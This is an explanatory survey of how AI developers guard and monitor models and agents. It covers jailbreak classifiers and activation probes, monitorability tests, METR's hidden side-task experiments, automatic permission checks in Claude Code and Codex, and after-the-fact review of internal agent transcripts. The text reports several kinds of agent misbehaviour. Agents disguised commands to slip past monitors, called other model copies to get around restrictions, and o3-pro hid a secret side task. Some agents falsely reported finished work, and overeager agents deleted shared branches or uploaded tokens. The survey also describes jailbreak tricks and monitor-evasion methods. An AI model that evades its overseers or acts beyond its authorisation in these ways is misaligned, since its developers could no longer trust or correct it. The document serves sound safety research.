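Attackers learned to make the prompt and the reply each look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes people who scattered fragments of a harmful question through a computer program and told the chatbot to reassemble it. Others had the chatbot replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the reply made no sense without the prompt. These tricks also made the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find tricks that reduce the chatbot's capability less.

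Anthropic responded with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply as the chatbot writes it, together with the prompt. This took more compute, so later versions ran a less demanding check first. Paid testers attacked each version, looking for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

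| Version | Computation, compared with the two-classifier system | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (newest) | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest version would refuse about 500 of every million requests. Some of those refusals would be justified, so fewer than 500 would be false alarms. The evidence on refusals and on how much computation the monitor needs is strong because it comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

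The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner, because the four rates rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. At the oldest system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the newest one would have produced only three or four, so finding one could be partly luck. The full jailbreak results are more reassuring: in about 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight answers out of the newest system, while testers had found four for the oldest. But the paid testers also found no such jailbreak for the third version in the table, and experts outside that programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

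### Probes on internal activations

The *probe* in the newest version is a tiny classifier that takes the chatbot's own activations as its input. Write **a**ₜ for the activations after *t* pieces of text, or tokens. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a logit, and turns the logit into a probability of harm:

*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*, and *p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ)).

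One odd word can make this probability jump, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives about 4%.

A second difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may open with the same harmless question about chemistry before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would pull the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers instead put most of the training weight on the points where the probe's score is highest, so the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it later if the conversation becomes harmful.

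The best probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe also needs far less computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

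Google DeepMind has also developed probes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both companies' systems target people who misuse a model. Neither system addresses the possibility that a model could learn during training to produce activations that evade the probe.

### Why a cheap check comes first

Suppose a first check costs *c*₁ per exchange and passes a share *e* of exchanges to a second check that costs *c*₂. The average cost is then

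*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the third version in the table, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. Average compute is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second classifier on everything would take, and most of that is used by the first check. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, lowers the average to about 0.055, about an eighth as much.

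Many false alarms are acceptable at the first check, because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Missing an attack is more serious, because the attack then never reaches the better classifier. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

Two checks in a row work best when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The newest version of their system therefore bases its final decision on a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

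Agents are also commonly monitored in stages. Claude Code has a two-stage check on its agent's actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human review.

### General models that review whole transcripts

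A probe or small classifier can recognise talk of nerve agents, but it is less suited to judging whether the fortieth command in a long session makes sense given what the user asked for. For that, developers prompt a general-purpose language model to review the whole transcript. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, and the monitors are now the main oversight of the AI agents that developers use internally.

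The quality of the review depends heavily on the model used as the monitor. In one of METR's tests, an agent assigned an unrelated task downloaded and ran a tool that looks for security weaknesses in a computer. GPT-4 Turbo reported no activity outside the task. GPT-4o detected the tool but classed it as possibly part of the job. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run of that kind.

Using AI to read transcripts thoroughly is expensive. In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the analysis at roughly $400,000.

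### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan and colleagues make monitorability testable by defining it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability therefore depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable by a monitor that does not understand French. Under this definition, the reasoning text must contain enough information to predict the property, but it need not faithfully describe what happens inside the agent.

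Researchers must know what the agent actually did before they can score a monitor. The study uses three kinds of test to establish this.

In an *intervention test*, researchers change one thing in the prompt and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint influenced the agent.

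*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in very few ways. In one, the agent has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid solutions, all based on special relativity. If the agent gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that solution in the agent's reasoning.

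*Outcome-property tests* use tasks where the result alone can show that the agent misbehaved. If a programming task is impossible and all its tests pass, the agent must have cheated. In other tests of this kind, researchers tell an agent to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's code while doing a legitimate job.

The score for each test, which the researchers call g-mean², is recall multiplied by specificity:

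g-mean² = *r* × (1 − *f*),

where *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The researchers chose this score because agents misbehave at different rates and the base rate does not affect it. The drawback is that it reveals nothing about precision, so a monitor can score 0.98 and still raise mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare.

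Intervention tests need an adjustment, because an agent that gives the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least

(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of the D answers given with the hint. Nobody can tell which ones, so the monitor gets full credit for recall if it flags at least 71% of them, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. Specificity is the geometric mean of its values with and without the hint, which lowers the score of a monitor that does well in only one condition. Process tests have no clear negative cases, since an agent can choose the right method and still slip on the arithmetic. For those, the score is simply recall.

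### What the OpenAI tests found

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and varied the information it received about the same agents. It did poorly to moderately well with only actions and final answers, much better with only the reasoning text, and generally best with everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unusual among the monitored models because its actions were relatively informative and its reasoning text was the least informative of any model tested.

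Reasoning text helped monitors least when the misbehaviour was simple. In some tests, the researchers removed an image or tool that the agent needed, and the agent falsely reported that it had finished the job. An agent can make such a false report without planning it in writing, and these were the only outcome-property tests in which the researchers found misbehaviour that left no trace in the reasoning.

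Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. A smaller model set to reason for longer can nearly match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. The researchers call this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a monitor weaker than the agent it watched scored higher when given more computation to think about the agent. The score rose faster when the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helped.

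The researchers checked whether their tests would detect a decline. During training, they rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning shrank, in some cases to filler words such as "Weasel", and its score fell sharply. They rewarded another model for avoiding three specific topics, including cheating. Its score fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations, so a narrower set of tests could easily have missed the change.

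All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured agents from the same company. Monitors also often flagged agents that had attempted sabotage and failed. These agents were labelled innocent in the answer key, so it is questionable whether some of the false alarms were errors.

### METR's hidden side tasks

METR tested agents and monitors against each other. It gave each agent an ordinary task, such as looking up the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, along with a secret side task and an instruction not to alert the monitor. The side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to solving a difficult puzzle. An agent won if it completed the side task without the monitor flagging the run.

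More capable models were better both as monitors and as agents trying to evade them. METR rates models by their *time horizon*, the length of task they can handle, measured by how long a person would need to do it. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped to predict how often the agent evaded detection. A cheap old model may therefore be an unreliable monitor for an expensive new one.

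Reading the agent's reasoning helped monitors much more with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught 52% without its reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. The gain may have been smaller because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning. METR corrected these figures in July 2026, having earlier reported 30% and 88% for GPT-5, a gain about twice as large.

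The most successful deception came from o3-pro, an OpenAI model. Its main task was to extract a password from a small chatbot, and its side task was to write a particular phrase in a file. It tried the phrase on the chatbot as a guess and then noted it in the file as a candidate password. Every monitor gave the run a low score. Such deception was rare, and most agents behaved in obviously suspicious ways, so the catch rates may overstate how well monitors would catch agents that are good at hiding. METR also found no convincing link between a task's length and how easy it was to monitor, but it tested only six main tasks and nine side tasks.

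### Objections to the measurements

Other developers have begun to use OpenAI's tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a similar-sized model with public weights. But researchers who worked with the tests OpenAI released have found problems with all three kinds.

Intervention tests work only on questions where the hint changes the agent's answer. When the critics ran hint tests on three DeepSeek models, the hint changed the answer on 16% to 24% of questions in two datasets and only 3% to 5% in a third. These questions also differed from model to model, so two models' scores on the same test may come from largely different questions. Process tests penalise an agent that finds a valid solution the experts did not list.

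Some of the programming tasks labelled impossible can be solved. Some of these tasks take a known solution and require one many times shorter. In one case, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct 93-character program, which the answer key would count as cheating. When the limit was an absurdly low 20 characters, the model treated it as a typo, relaxed it and wrote a sensible program. Whether that is cheating is debatable. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the critics switched from the broadest definition of cheating to the narrowest.

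A deeper objection is that only outcome-property tests concern misbehaviour, and an agent that explains its physics clearly may not be equally open about sabotage. Guan and colleagues report some correlation between harmless and harmful tests on the models they studied. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares 12 models' scores on six of the evaluations with how well each model could follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. The relationship differed between evaluations, which suggests that they do not all measure the same thing.

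The critics would prefer tests based on transcripts of real incidents in which strong models did harm. AI companies presumably hold many such transcripts but have little commercial reason to publish them, so the critics suggest that researchers pool the cases they find.

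## How do automatic checks approve an agent's actions before they run?

A blocking check judges an action while the agent waits, so it has less time than a monitor that reviews a finished transcript. It usually replaces a person who would otherwise click "approve". The two best-documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Anthropic keeps a log of times when its agents did more than their users wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they try to help but go beyond what the user would approve. It tuned auto mode to catch these actions and honest mistakes, such as deleting a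 shared resource that the agent mistook for a test copy. Auto mode should also block harmful actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads.

### Three tiers of permission in Claude Code

Most actions do not reach auto mode's classifier. Those in the first tier skip it because they cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, or because the user's settings already allow them. Some users' settings allow every Python command, and a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending data over the internet. Auto mode suspends such broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular set of tests.

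The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. Claude Code allows these without sending them to the classifier because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, however, edits to certain protected files do go to the classifier.

The third tier covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and launching helper agents. The classifier, a language model with a long list of written rules, must approve each of these actions before it runs. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

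The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. Like any second check on flagged cases, this stage reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Under the rules, the model must check an action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. The block list covers actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, switching off security logs and skipping a required review. The model must judge an action by its effect, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to take the script's contents into account. Anything the agent decided to do on its own is unauthorised until the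 user approves it, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as approval.

### What Anthropic withholds from the classifier

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, which are the commands and other requests through which the agent acts. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions in them.

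Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding results from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine who owns the job, or whether the agent found it in a list or made up the name. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. For instance, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result.

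Tool results still reach the agent, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that resembles an injected instruction. Helper agents need extra checks because the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, which makes every task look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts and the helper's work before the main agent reads the report.

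### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These limits prevent an agent from trying variations until one gets through.

An unattended run may have no user to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. The limit therefore no longer guarantees that a persistent agent will stop.

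Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push" (don't upload changes), the classifier blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier has to find that message in the conversation each time it checks an action, and the message can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to put the rule in the settings instead.

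### Error rates and the problem of consent

Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026. It measured the false-alarm rate on real actions by its employees' agents. The 52 overreaching actions are also real and come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
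|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it more than doubles the miss rate on overreaching actions, to 17%. That rate is rough because it is based on about nine misses, and it may be too low because it covers only overreaching actions that people noticed.

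If one action in 500 were dangerous, about seven in ten blocked actions would still be harmless. Users can tolerate this because a mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once rather than ending the session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although the user said nothing about overwriting it. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

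According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, for example, because it doesn't name the branch. Approval normally covers only one action. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user consents.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every command. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

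### Codex's sandbox and its reviewer

Codex relies first on a *sandbox*, a set of limits on which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, they also apply to any program that Codex starts. In the usual mode for local work, Codex can read files, edit those in its project folder and run routine commands, but any attempt to change a file elsewhere fails. The sandbox does not check the purpose of an action, so Codex can still do damage within these limits.

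Sometimes an agent has a legitimate reason to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as downloading a software package, and Codex then has to ask for approval. The request goes to the user by default, or to a second Codex agent if Auto-review is on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request but not the sandbox's limits.

OpenAI's reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. This gives it much of the information that Anthropic withholds from its reviewer. For example, it can find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation. However, it is also more exposed to planted instructions and to the main agent's account of what it is doing.

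Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which pressures it to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

If the reviewer denies a request, the main agent has to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Within a single turn, Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still deny it.

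### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

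Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3. The snapshot is good evidence of convenience but provides little evidence of safety, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To assess safety, the researchers used test sets of dangerous actions, most of them artificial.

| Type of threat | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as weakening security or causing irreversible changes | 90.3% |
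| Prompt injection that runs outside code, exposes secrets or uploads data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection of all tested kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors | 96.1% |

The 99.3% was the main figure for prompt injection, while the 90.2% appeared in a footnote. The researchers say the extra misses were mostly cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and that they often agreed with it. The counting rule behind the MonitoringBench figure is also lenient in one respect, since a run counts as caught if the reviewer would deny any one of its actions.

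OpenAI says Auto-review should not be treated as a guarantee of security. People and automated systems that tested the reviewer by attacking it (*red-teaming*) found cases where they could mislead it into approving a command. OpenAI also says the check does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. For that risk, OpenAI recommends other monitoring, including of the model's reasoning text.

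The sandbox and the reviewer protect users only when they are turned on. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer without a sandbox or Auto-review, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger.

### Does auto mode reduce harm in real use?

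In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of real Claude Code sessions from May and June. The comparison used sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

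Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison does not establish that auto mode caused the difference, because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who chose auto mode may have had safer projects or given clearer instructions. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic's article does not say what share of sessions was flagged in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, which would reverse the result.

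The grading may also be unreliable, because the model had to judge whether a user had asked for an action, which is the judgement that auto mode's own classifier most often got wrong. Anthropic has stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did, although the setting was artificial.

### Red-team results

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the successful attacks and changed auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public or private. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

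On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but it also let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence because Anthropic had tailored its changes to the other attacks. These results don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, where few actions resemble deliberate attacks.

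Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of when a check should block a risky change. A check that blocks the change as soon as an agent writes it will stop a lot of work that would never have caused harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to prevent the damage.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. That drop reflects the sandbox as well as the reviewer, because full access removes both.

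The comparison between companies is already dated. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and it describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero for Claude Code also does not apply to every attack. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes an outside researcher who got past auto mode in three of five runs that August. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they support Willison's (2026) request for more independent confirmation.

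### Outside tests on ambiguous requests

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate on tasks where the user's goal is clear but the limits are not. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks in software operations and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

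Part of the problem was that the classifier does not review edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. An agent can sometimes achieve the effect of a dangerous command by editing a file instead. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks.

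In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with another coding agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 tasks in November. They then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

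| | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

When no limits were stated, the checks barely distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. The products' miss rates are hard to compare because each check reviewed its own agent's actions. The rates also vary from run to run, and Claude Code's classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 unauthorised actions in three runs.

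The miss rates are high partly because of how the researchers defined an error. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A careful person given the same request could not have known that without asking. A check could still have blocked the deletion and let the user decide, but it would then have blocked many authorised deletions too.

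Using a stronger model as the checker did not stop unauthorised actions from being wrongly approved. Codex's check approved 77 of the 84 unauthorised actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's check approved 10 with its usual model and 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus 5.5 refused every request at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

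In a further test, Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common checking procedure. Adding tool results did not reduce the overall miss rate with the original requests, but lowered it from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated. The improvement was largest for cancelling jobs, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because the command contained only a job number and the owner's name was in an earlier result. Withholding tool results, as Anthropic does, can therefore increase the miss rate, although this test did not include the planted instructions that Anthropic's decision guards against.

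Codex's reviewer also approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. The reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with stated limits, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low rating for authorisation. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

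Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When the three agents restarted the tasks with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code left everything in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. However, the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so every limit was complete and correct. Users would have to think of the limits themselves before the agent starts work.

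## How do AI developers review their agents' work afterwards?

A blocking check covers one action at a time, and many actions never reach it, so developers also review their agents' sessions after the actions have taken effect. They do this mainly for the agents that their own staff use to write code, run experiments and help train new models. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' main worry, which is that an agent whose aims differ from its developers' could use its access to sabotage their research into AI risks.

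### From transcript to response

A typical review has five steps:

1. Software collects a transcript of what the agent did, often with its reasoning text.
2. A monitor reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it is.
3. Further filters discard most of the transcripts that the monitor flagged.
4. People read the rest and judge whether the behaviour is a real concern.
5. Someone decides on a response, such as stopping the agent.

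A harmful session can drop out at any of the first four steps. Write *c* for the monitoring coverage, *r*₁ for the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, *r*₂ for the share of those that survive the filters, and *r*₃ for the share of those that people recognise as harmful. If harmful sessions are as common in the part the monitor covers as elsewhere, the share that leads to a response is

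*c* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃.

Suppose the monitor covers every session and flags 90% of the harmful ones, the filters keep 80% of those, and people recognise 90% of the ones they read. About 65% of harmful sessions then get a response. If the monitor covers only half of all sessions, the figure falls to 32%, even though the monitor still flags 90% of the harmful sessions it covers.

### What delay costs

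Engineers can often restore a file from a backup long after an agent has deleted it, but they can't make a leaked password secret again. They have to replace it and find out who used it in the meantime. A delay in review also gives the agent time to build on what it has done, and other agents time to join in.

Developers accept the delay partly because false alarms are less disruptive when work is reviewed afterwards. A blocking check that wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless actions would interrupt agents 10,000 times. A monitor that reviews finished work can raise the same alarms without interrupting the work, and filters can remove most of them before a person has to look.

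A reviewer with the whole transcript can also connect steps that look routine on their own, such as reading a file of customer names at step 10 and sending a report to an outside address at step 200.

Some misbehaviour does little damage if people find it in time. Sabotaged safety research is dangerous mainly because someone may rely on the result, so a review the next day could be soon enough. Developers who store transcripts can also recheck old sessions when they have a better monitor or learn of a new kind of misbehaviour.

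### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time. It received everything an agent had read and done, including the agent's reasoning text. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups that OpenAI had not yet connected. Serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

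Over five months, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or six to seven a day, and none at the highest level. Many came from deliberate tests. People can easily read that many transcripts, but the count could be low either because agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor rarely detected it. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may catch only the obvious cases.

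Some of the agents had disguised commands to avoid being flagged by a monitor, or had called other copies of the model to get around a restriction. Others had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to reach a goal the user had set. It found no sabotage and no evidence of aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

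Even when a flagged transcript shows clearly what an agent did, it can be hard to tell why. In one session, an agent was asked "What is the time?" hundreds of times and eventually began writing its own instructions, including one to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. A reader of OpenAI's account disagreed, arguing that the agent seemed to be trying to make the questions stop. The explanation affects the response, because engineers might fix confusion by breaking the loop, while deliberate manipulation would call for changes to the model's training.

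Critics also objected to using OpenAI's latest model to monitor agents built on the same model. If the model did start scheming against its developers, it might not report agents built on it. The researcher who had presented the work agreed that this was a concern and said that OpenAI needed to watch for such collusion and measure it. He still defended using the strongest models, because most of the misbehaviour found so far came from agents trying too hard to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it, and because OpenAI reviewed every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

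The reply is reasonable for the misbehaviour OpenAI has found, but OpenAI found much of it with these same monitors. If the monitors had been protecting other copies of themselves, the record would look much the same. Older models provide some independence, though related models may share blind spots even if they don't intend to collude.

### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic also has monitors that flag transcripts of its internal agents for people to review. It tests the monitors on artificial attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often the monitors flag these transcripts but not how many would reach a person, so in the notation above it publishes *r*₁ but not *r*₂.

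Anthropic added a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had been worried about long sessions in which the agent had network access, and those are hard to reproduce in a day. This is good evidence that monitoring a model after its internal release finds behaviour that a short test misses.

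Anthropic has also used stored transcripts to look for incidents it might have missed. In 2026 it disclosed four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic then searched its past transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts more closely. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

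Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how often the search misses incidents. A search that missed one in five such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. The four also had the same cause, so the search may have been worse at finding incidents with other causes.

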